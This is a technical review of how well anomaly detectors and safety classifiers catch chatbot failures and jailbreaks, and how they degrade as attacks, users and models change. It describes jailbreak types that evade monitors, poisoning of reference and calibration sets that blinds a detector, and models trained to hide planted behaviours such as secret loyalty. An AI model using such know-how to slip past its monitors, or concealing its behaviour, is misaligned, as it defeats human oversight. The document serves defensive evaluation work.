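Some of the test failures resemble one another, which complicates the comparison. For example, when the researchers added examples of hidden tool use to the training data, recall on deception about missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. The increase may only reflect the similarity between these two kinds of failure.

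To separate the effect of similarity from that of variety, they compared two arrangements. In the "union", they trained six classifiers, each with one additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" arrangement, they trained a single classifier with all six additional kinds. Both arrangements can benefit from training data that includes a failure similar to the one being tested, but only the second learns from all six kinds at once.

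| Kind of failure tested | Original classifier | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

These figures are again for Gemma 2 9B. Variety clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but elsewhere it made little difference or gave slightly worse results. The comparison somewhat favours the union, because six classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless conversations can together flag up to 6%. Across all six pretrained models, only the detection of scheming improved consistently. Recall on insecure code never exceeded 10.2%.

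Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone, though in their tests it helped more on average than anomaly detection did. The all-but-one classifiers had an average recall of 51.8% on the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both anomaly scores. The anomaly scores did better on jailbreaks and marginally better on sycophancy and controlling responses, while the varied data did far better on scheming and the two kinds of tool deception. For a team that already trains on examples of several failures, it is more useful to know how much an anomaly detector would add.

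### Do left-out failures stand for unforeseen ones?

MOOD contains more than 10,000 harmful conversations of the left-out kinds, enough to measure recall on each kind fairly precisely. But any prediction of how a monitor will handle an eighth kind rests on only seven cases, and recall on them ranges from under 1% to 90%. The average gain depends on which seven the researchers chose. If they had replaced jailbreaks with another kind of failure on which the anomaly scores made no difference, the average gain would have been 4.5 points instead of 7.9.

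The gain also depends on the threshold. When Feng and colleagues set it so that only 0.5% of familiar harmless conversations triggered an alarm, adding both anomaly scores raised the average across the eight sets by just 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%.

No set of tests can show that a detector will catch every new kind of failure. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any definition of normal data, there is some kind of unfamiliar data on which the detector does no better than guessing. This is because one can always pick unfamiliar items that the detector scores as normal. The monitors in MOOD perform close to chance on insecure code.

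The theorem doesn't imply that failures like this are common. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) argues that detection is often learnable in a weaker sense, in which the number of examples a detector needs may vary from case to case. This may explain why detectors often work in practice even though no single guarantee covers every case.

A detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would still miss some of a model's errors, because models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated such a detector, which missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments.

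How new a left-out failure is to the detector depends on what stays in the training data. Fomin trained classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using 18 public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. AUROC was 0.996 with a random split, where training and test prompts came from the same collections, and fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole collection at a time. The drop may be partly because the classifiers had learned each collection's style.

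The classifiers sometimes missed many more attacks when Fomin left a whole category out of the training data. Recall on openly harmful requests was 71.1% when one of two similar collections remained in the training data, and 44.6% when both were removed. For jailbreaks, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference. These were supervised classifiers that scored prompts, but an anomaly detector built on a classifier's activations could have the same weakness. A team running its own test should therefore leave out related failures together, such as every kind of deception about tools.

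The team should also include harmless conversations that share the unusual feature. If it leaves out deception about failed tools, it needs conversations in which a tool fails and the chatbot admits it. Otherwise, a detector that flags every error message will appear to recognise deception. MOOD's only unfamiliar harmless conversations are in Swahili.

For failures that someone can describe, there may be an easier method than anomaly detection. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested a commercial model that reads a conversation and gives the probability that it shows a named failure, such as sycophancy. Without training examples, the model had a median AUROC of 0.886 across 31 test collections. AUROC can't be compared directly with recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but the result suggests that a short description can often replace labelled examples. All seven failures in MOOD are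 easy to describe, so they serve only as stand-ins for failures that nobody can yet describe. Results on them are little evidence of whether anomaly detection is the best way to catch those seven.

Newly discovered failures make better stand-ins. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a growing collection of small tests based on recent research, online forums and reports of new vulnerabilities. Independent organisations would keep some of the tests private so that developers couldn't train on them. A team can do something similar by saving a dated copy of its detector, with the threshold fixed, and running it on each kind of failure that people discover later. The team couldn't have prepared the detector for those failures.

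## Measuring detection at a false-alarm rate a team can bear

Most published tests summarise a detector by its AUROC, which averages performance over every possible threshold, including those at which half of all harmless items raise an alarm. A team uses only one threshold, which must be high enough for reviewers to keep up with the alarms.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless responses. Suppose detector A scores every bad response above 92% of the harmless ones and below the other 8%. Its AUROC is 0.92, but the threshold lies above every bad response, so A catches none of them. Detector B scores 84% of the bad responses above all the harmless ones and the other 16% at the median harmless score. Its AUROC is also 0.92 (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5), but it catches 84% of the bad responses.

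### High AUROC, almost no detection

MTK, a detector that ranks a prompt's harmless and harmful neighbours at each layer, resembles detector A. Tehabsim and colleagues tested it on twelve types of jailbreak prompt, with the threshold set to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA jailbreaks but caught only one of 500 (0.2%) at that threshold.

AUROC gives a reasonable idea of recall only if the scores have a convenient shape. If the scores of harmless and bad items both follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false-positive rate F,

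recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − F))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For an AUROC of 0.918 and a rate of 5%, this gives 63%. MTK's scores for SAA prompts evidently had a different shape, with nearly all of them bunched below the threshold.

The table shows MTK's AUROC and its recall at the 5% setting for five of the twelve types. The Zulu jailbreaks are harmful requests translated into Zulu. DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite a request until it works.

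| Jailbreak type | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
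| Average of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

No attack type is consistently easy or hard to detect across models. AutoDAN prompts are among the easiest to catch on Llama-3 and among the hardest on Mistral, although the AUROC is above 0.92 on both. A team can therefore learn very little from an average recall of 60.8% about its protection against any particular attack.

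A small change in the threshold can also reverse a result. On Llama-2, recall for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms in 500 harmless prompts. Testing at a single threshold can miss such a jump, so it helps to plot recall against the false-positive rate.

Other detectors that use a model's internals had similar gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a supervised probe. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. Across four detectors and four models, in 11 of the 16 combinations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20% on at least one large group of jailbreaks.

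### Results at a 1% false-positive rate

With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, the best result from the four internal detectors on any model was an average recall of 41.6% across the twelve types. The supervised probe, trained on 800 harmful prompts, achieved this on Llama-3. MTK averaged 12.5% on Llama-2, 16.0% on Mistral, 17.4% on Llama-3 and 36.9% on Vicuna, where it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts instead of the intended 1%. Even 1% is fifty times the 0.02% that three reviewers could handle in the earlier example of a million responses a day.

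The ranking of detectors can change too. Perplexity measured in a sliding window had an average AUROC of only 0.574 on Llama-2, little better than guessing, while MTK had 0.935. But at the 1% setting, perplexity caught 17.1% of jailbreaks on average and MTK caught 12.5%. About half of perplexity's average came from SAA, an attack it caught every time because of the odd-looking suffixes. Perplexity also caught every SAA prompt on Llama-3 and Mistral, and a quarter of them on Vicuna. A team choosing by AUROC would have rejected the only detector in the study that reliably caught SAA on three of the four models.

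These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. The detectors scored prompts, and a jailbreak prompt counted as bad whether or not the chatbot would have answered it. The figures therefore measure how well a detector recognises attacks, not how many harmful responses it would find.

### How the reference set changes the result

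To test how much MTK's reference set matters, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts shaped like SAA jailbreaks. None of the new examples appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They refitted the detector and reset the 5% threshold each time and averaged the results over three reference sets.

| Model | SAA recall: original | Control | SAA-shaped | Other eleven types: original | Control | SAA-shaped |
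|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the new examples raised recall for SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered average recall for the other eleven types by about six points. The results on Vicuna were similar. On Llama-2, the control lowered recall for the other types just as much, so the SAA-shaped examples probably did not cause that loss. On Mistral, the new examples did not improve detection of SAA and ruined detection of nearly all the other types.

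A team that repairs a known gap can therefore open others without noticing, unless it reruns the whole test after each change. The experiment also mixes anomaly detection with supervised detection, because someone had to know about SAA to write the 200 examples. The 100% result therefore doesn't measure how MTK would handle an attack that nobody had foreseen.

When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new reference sets at random, recall for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the first table came from the random seed in MTK's published settings, while the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. By average AUROC, the published seed ranked first of about 50 on three models and second on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but the published results are evidently close to the best that MTK achieves.

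MTK's harmful examples for Llama-2 contained three formatting errors. These errors raised the AUROC for SAA, but they do not explain the low recall at the 5% setting.

### How many test items are enough?

If a threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate on 200 calibration items, only two of them lie above it. The true false-positive rate on new items of the same kind could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

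*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a guide to methods that guarantee a chosen error rate on average, recommends about 1,000 calibration items for a target of 10%. With that many items, the actual rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. A formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the same relative precision takes about 11,000 items for a target of 1% and about 111,000 for a target of 0.1%.

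The team then needs a separate set of harmless items to check the false-alarm rate, because the threshold was chosen to meet the target on the calibration set. If none of 3,000 harmless items raises an alarm, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If one item raises an alarm, the team needs about 4,700 items to make the same claim, and if two do, about 6,300. To claim a rate below 0.02% with the same confidence, it needs 15,000 items with no alarms.

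Few published tests are this large. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false-positive rates on 500 prompts from real users. At the 1% setting on Llama-3, MTK flagged three of them, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.1% and 1.7%.

Measuring recall accurately requires enough bad items of each type. One of the twelve types, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote requests to be more persuasive, had only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, or 74%, but the true recall could be anywhere from 49% to 91%.

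A large test set can also mislead if its items are too similar. The 500 SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so they were closer to one example repeated 500 times. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set from 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3, so the failure was not specific to one request. Removing the suffixes raised recall to 96.9%. The suffixes evidently hid these prompts from MTK on the two Llama models, but on Vicuna, removing them raised recall only from 1.8% to 6.7%.

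### Recognising the source instead of the harm

Even a large test can measure the wrong thing. If all the safe examples are instructions written for a chatbot and all the harmful ones are social media posts, a detector can do well just by recognising the source.

Fomin's supervised classifiers did worse on collections left out of their training data. Fomin also tested how well another classifier could identify each prompt's collection from features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those, knowing the collection was enough to know the label.

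This shows that the shortcut is available, but not how much the safety classifiers relied on it. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections, AUROC fell by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, but other features may have carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop on unfamiliar collections.

An anomaly detector learns only from safe examples, so it can't learn that posts are harmful. But if those examples are all instructions, any post is unusual, including a harmless one. If the test contains only harmful posts, every alarm caused by their unfamiliar style counts as a success.

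Trust The Typical, the embedding-based detector by Ganguly and colleagues, was tested this way. Its safe examples were mostly instructions and conversations, while several of the toxic collections, including HatEval and OffensEval, came from social media. It did very well on the toxic collections, much worse on harmful prompts, which look more like the safe examples, and no better than guessing on responses from a single collection.

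This decline could have occurred because the detector mostly recognised sources, or because insults are easier to detect than politely worded harmful requests. Two results in the paper could help decide between these explanations.

One test uses OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and a set of toxic prompts from the same project, so differences in source should matter less. The two versions of the detector had AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they missed 22% and 25% of the toxic prompts, if the paper defines its error rate here as it does in its other tests.

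This is evidence that the method can detect more than a change of source. However, Ganguly and colleagues had refitted the detector on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, a reference set that closely matches the test. The result therefore doesn't show how the general version would treat a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

Without refitting, the detector also had an AUROC above 0.995 for harmful prompts about computer code and human resources. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that it generalises across subjects. But the safe prompts in the test were still general instructions, so a detector that flagged every question about code or hiring, harmless or not, would do just as well. To rule this out, the test would need to include harmless questions about those subjects.

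Labels can also make results confusing. In another test, on the WildGuardMix collection, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either harmful or adversarial. An alarm about a harmless prompt written in the style of an attack therefore counted as correct.

### Controls for the shortcut

The most direct control is to give the detector harmless texts from the same source as the harmful ones. Collections of offensive posts often include posts that people judged inoffensive, so this may take little extra work. If the harmless posts also get high scores, the detector is reacting to the source.

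Matched pairs are a stricter test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same length and grammar, such as turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. They then tested supervised probes that read activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes had classified 98.6% to 100% of the original test data correctly, but they recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless and flagged the rest.

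Accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100% when the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the harmful prompts' sentence patterns. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

These were supervised probes on prompts, but the same control works for anomaly detectors and for responses. A team could pair a response that explains how to pick a lock with one that explains how to oil a lock in the same number of steps. For a failure involving tools, it could pair a false report of success with an honest report of the same error. The detector should score the bad response in each pair higher. If it does so in only about half the pairs, it hasn't learned anything about that failure, even if its AUROC on mixed collections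 is high.

Comparing a detector with a crude baseline is also useful. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, and its accuracy on the same data was between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. If counting words is enough to score well on a test, a high score is no evidence that a detector relies on anything more than wording.

### Planting known flaws

Tests on labelled items measure whether a detector scores bad items highly, but not whether a search would lead anyone to a flaw in the model. To measure that, one group can plant a flaw and another group, or a program, can try to find it.

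In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, or invented citations, and trained the models not to admit it. A program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The researchers ran the program 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

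The program found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Some tools that gave useful evidence in separate tests didn't help, because the program rarely used them, couldn't pick out the relevant evidence, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A detector with excellent recall could fail for the same reasons if its alarms don't help reviewers understand what is wrong.

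One of the tools resembled an anomaly search. It held conversations with each model based on 106 standard scenarios and kept the 50 that scored highest for being concerning and bizarre. Overall, the program did slightly worse with these conversations than with chat alone, succeeding in 30.9% of runs. It found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. The scenarios mostly involved sabotage, which may explain the weak overall result, since choosing the oddest conversations can't reveal a behaviour that none of them brings out.

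How the researchers planted a behaviour also affected how easy it was to find. With the best tool, the program succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned it from example conversations. The success rate on planted flaws is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate on flaws that arise by accident.

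The scoring also favours guessing, because every model in the collection has a flaw and each run allows ten guesses. A program given the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without examining the model and be right 71% of the time, more often than the program in the study was with any of the tools. That program was not given the list, but later tools may be tuned on it, and the researchers used 12 of the models to develop theirs.

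*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test needs models without planted flaws. The researchers trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. With the add-on, the same program succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. This is only slightly above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool. The add-on also has a high false-positive rate, which a test on flawed models alone would largely hide. When the researchers applied it to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the add-on's training examples and were absent from the model.

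A team can run a smaller version of this experiment on its own review process. It could mix 100 known bad responses into a day's traffic, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many the detector flags and how many of those the reviewers confirm. If the detector flags 60 and the reviewers confirm 45, the detector's recall is 60%, but the whole process finds 45%. The planted responses should include several kinds of failure, and the team has to remove them from its records afterwards to keep them out of the reference set.

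Attackers who know how a detector works and adapt to it are a harder test than any of these.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- What the detector scored (prompts, responses or whole conversations), and on which models.
- Recall for each type of failure, with the number of distinct examples, at a false-positive rate the team can afford.
- The false-positive rate measured on separate harmless items from real users, with its margin of error.
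- The sources of the reference set, the calibration set and the test items, and whether any of them contain examples of the failures being tested.
- The range of results over several randomly drawn reference sets.
- Results on matched pairs, or on harmless items from the same source as the harmful ones.
- Results on types of failure left out of the detector's development.
- How people or programs decided which items were bad, and how often they were wrong.
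- For a search, the share of planted flaws it found and the number it reported in models that had none.

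## Keeping the detector accurate as attacks, users and chatbots change

A detector that did well in tests can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because attackers invent new jailbreaks, users make new kinds of requests, and developers replace the chatbot's model. Each of these changes affects different parts of the detector and has a different effect on the number of alarms.

| Change | What goes out of date | Effect on alarms |
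|---|---|---|
| New attacks | Any harmful examples the detector uses, and the team's estimate of its recall | A rise if the attacks look unusual, no change if they look ordinary |
| New harmless uses | The reference set and the calibration set | A rise in false alarms about one topic, language or feature |
| An updated chatbot | The reference set and the threshold | A sudden rise or fall across many topics after the update |

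A team can tell these causes apart by regularly sending the chatbot the same harmless prompts. If the share of these prompts that raises an alarm changes noticeably, the chatbot has probably changed. If that share stays the same while alarms from real traffic rise, the users or attackers have changed, and reviewers need to read some of the alarms to find out which.

Attack queries that look ordinary one at a time may still be detectable in a large batch. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a way to detect people trying to copy a model by sending it many queries. The method compares the embeddings of 1,500 queries at a time with those of earlier harmless traffic. It flagged 93.7% of batches when attackers sent 10% of the queries, 59.0% when they sent 5%, and 0.3% of harmless batches.

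### How a fixed detector falls behind

To measure the effect of new attacks, Piet and colleagues used prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of their jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly, and added a harmful request to each.

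The detector was Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on the first month of data as a safety classifier that scored prompts. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the classifier every week, adding that week's prompts to the training data with the classifier's own labels, which they treated as correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, recall over the whole period was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on human labels also gave 99.7%.

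Self-training worked less well when the classifier started with less labelled data. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

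The self-trained classifier could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1% when it started with one week of labelled data, and monthly retraining barely helped. When it started with a month of labelled data, monthly retraining still gave 99.7% recall in the final month. Good starting data seem to matter more than frequent retraining.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the classifier was least certain about. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% after retraining on all the prompts. It was 97.8% after retraining on the most uncertain half, and 96.8% after retraining on the most uncertain tenth. They ran most of these variants only once, so small differences mean little, but discarding the easy prompts clearly removed the benefit of retraining.

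The data probably made self-training look easier than it would be in practice. The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat used only 76 jailbreaks, or about 40 prompts per jailbreak, so a classifier that recognises a jailbreak the first time can learn from the many copies that follow. But this classifier missed most AutoDAN prompts, which its training data did not include. If these had appeared in the weekly data, self-training would have added most of them as harmless examples. Piet and colleagues therefore proposed a complement, Active Monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect on a model.

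### What carries over to anomaly detectors

A team can update an anomaly detector by adding each week's unflagged responses to the reference set. This helps the detector keep up with gradual changes in harmless use. But it gains less from updates than a classifier does, because it learns only from normal examples. It learns nothing from the attacks it flags, since they stay out of the reference set. Attacks it misses are added to the set, which makes similar attacks look more normal.

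Automatic updates also can't correct the worst false alarms. If a detector flags nearly every Swahili conversation, the unflagged conversations used to update it will include almost no Swahili. Someone has to add examples deliberately, as Feng and colleagues did with their 20 harmless conversations.

Updating the calibration set this way causes a further problem. Suppose that the threshold first flags 1% of harmless responses, and each week the team resets it using only the responses that raised no alarm the week before. The new threshold flags the original 1% plus 1% of the remaining 99%, or 1.99% in total. After ten updates, the false-positive rate is

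1 − 0.99¹¹ = 10.5%

The calibration set should therefore be a random sample of all harmless responses, including those that raised false alarms.

### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an anomaly detector to choose new training data for a safety classifier, a small GPT-2 model that labels prompts safe or unsafe. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activations to the nearer of two averages, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. A plainly worded harmful request gets a low score because it resembles familiar unsafe prompts, while a jailbreak written in code should be far from both averages and get a high score.

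The detector had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8% on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. This implies about 33 false alarms among the ordinary prompts, a false-positive rate of 3.5%, although the threshold flagged only 1% of the training prompts. If 100 prompts in a million were jailbreaks, precision would fall to about 0.3% at the same recall and false-positive rate. The detector's training also used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unusual input, so these results don't show how well it would detect jailbreaks if trained without harmful examples.

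The classifier then trains on the flagged prompts one at a time. It reached its best recall on each new type of jailbreak after 2 to 38 prompts, with a median of 2. Prompts in Zulu or in Base64, a way of encoding text, took longer to learn than prompts that put a request inside a fixed template.

Yang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, to limit the loss of the classifier's existing abilities. The F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% when they retrained the whole model. A classifier that labeled all of these prompts unsafe would also score about 80%, because 640 of them were unsafe. Full retraining may therefore have made the model block almost everything, which would also explain why it caught every jailbreak.

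In another test, one classifier learned all ten types in turn and caught every test jailbreak. But the researchers tested each type just after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier still recognised the first type after learning the tenth.

The experiments also used only correctly flagged jailbreaks for training. In real traffic, nearly all flagged prompts could be harmless, and automatically labeling them unsafe and training on them would teach the classifier to block unusual but legitimate requests. A person needs to check the flagged prompts before they are used for training.

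### New harms in ordinary language

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past a commercial safety classifier. AdaptiveGuard's detector did not flag the conversations for two of them, false claims about which country owns a territory and misinformation that could cause physical harm, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to those threats. For the other four, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the examples.

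The commercial classifier belongs to Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers. The researchers' own system scores each conversation by its average cosine distance from the ten nearest training conversations and groups the high-scoring ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. If it is a new harm, language models write harmful and harmless examples on the same subject, and the system retrains the classifier. It also recalculates the anomaly threshold so a subject it has learned no longer counts as new.

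Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. But these results are weak evidence of how well the anomaly score works, because the company learned of new harmful subjects mainly from customers. Waiting for 30 similar conversations would also miss rare failures.

Once reviewers have confirmed some attacks, they may want to know whether the attacks are a new kind. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each attack prompt with every known kind, using the Mahalanobis distance of its activations. For each kind, they calculate

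p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of stored prompts of that kind. They average −log p over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 if the prompts belong to that kind, and higher if they don't. The method raises an alarm only when the average is high for every known kind three times in a row, so a switch between familiar attacks should rarely cause one. It detected 45.8% of new kinds, and a version that used the whole history detected 64.8%.

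### When the chatbot changes

A team that builds on another company's model may not know when that model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Each check requests a single token and compares the model's probabilities with earlier ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends blocking a new model version until it passes the team's own tests, but this works only if the provider lets the team keep using the old version.

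Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updating a model changes a classifier's false-positive rate. They trained classifiers on the activations of models with up to 9 billion parameters as the models processed prompts, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model but kept the same classifier and threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by about 95% in another.

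The largest rise in the false-alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, occurred when an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. With a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The fall in the rate occurred between two instruction-following versions of the same model. A team watching only the number of alarms might have taken this for an improvement, even though recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

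AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more scores then exceed the threshold. Most of the large changes involved replacing a base model, which a company with a working chatbot would seldom do. Of the nine comparisons that mostly involved models already trained to follow instructions, three had a large change.

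Other updates do damage the order of the scores. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested similar classifiers on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

Shire and Kim corrected the false-positive rate without new labels. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in the nine comparisons where they tried it. An anomaly detector also needs a new threshold, and its reference set may still reflect the old chatbot. If the detector scores responses, the team has to collect new ones from the updated chatbot.

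The new responses may contain new flaws. If a team had rebuilt its reference set entirely from GPT-5.1's responses, its detector would have treated the overuse of "goblin" as normal. Comparing the old and new responses to the same prompts before replacing any of the reference set can help a team catch such flaws. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal. If 12 of 1,000 prompts change from answered to refused and 8 change the other way, this share is 2%, although the refusal rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. The team can then focus its review on those 20 prompts. This measure would still miss the overuse of "goblin", because it ignores changes in an answer's content.

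### When a real flaw becomes "normal"

Adding dismissed alarms to the reference set can reduce false alarms, but it can also hide real flaws that reviewers dismissed by mistake. Suppose a detector scores each response by its distance from the fifth-nearest reference example. In one week, a flaw causes 50 similar alarms, of which reviewers correctly confirm 45 and wrongly dismiss five. If the team adds those five responses to the reference set, every later response of this kind will have five close neighbours and get a low score, so the detector will stop flagging the flaw.

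Attackers can exploit such updates. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier research in which poisoned training data shifted what a detector had learned as normal. A few harmful examples in the data used to set a threshold can also ruin it. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 supposedly harmless ones, recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. The threshold was set so that 1% of the prompts scored above it, and the ten harmful prompts made up that 1%, which pushed the threshold above every harmless score.

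A person should therefore read each dismissed alarm before it enters the reference or calibration set, and leave out any that nobody could reproduce. Comparing each candidate with confirmed vulnerabilities would help in the example above, because the five dismissed responses closely resemble the 45 that reviewers confirmed. The team should also keep dated copies of both sets so it can undo a bad update. For this reason, Ming and colleagues retrain their classifier from the same base model each time.

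After every update, the team should rerun a fixed test set of harmless responses and confirmed failures of each type. These test cases should never enter the reference set. Ming and colleagues release a new version only if its F1 score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. A team using an anomaly detector can run a similar check by comparing recall on each type of failure before and after the update, at the same false-positive rate. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of unfamiliar cases to the fixed one, because a detector can keep doing well on old failures while missing new ones.
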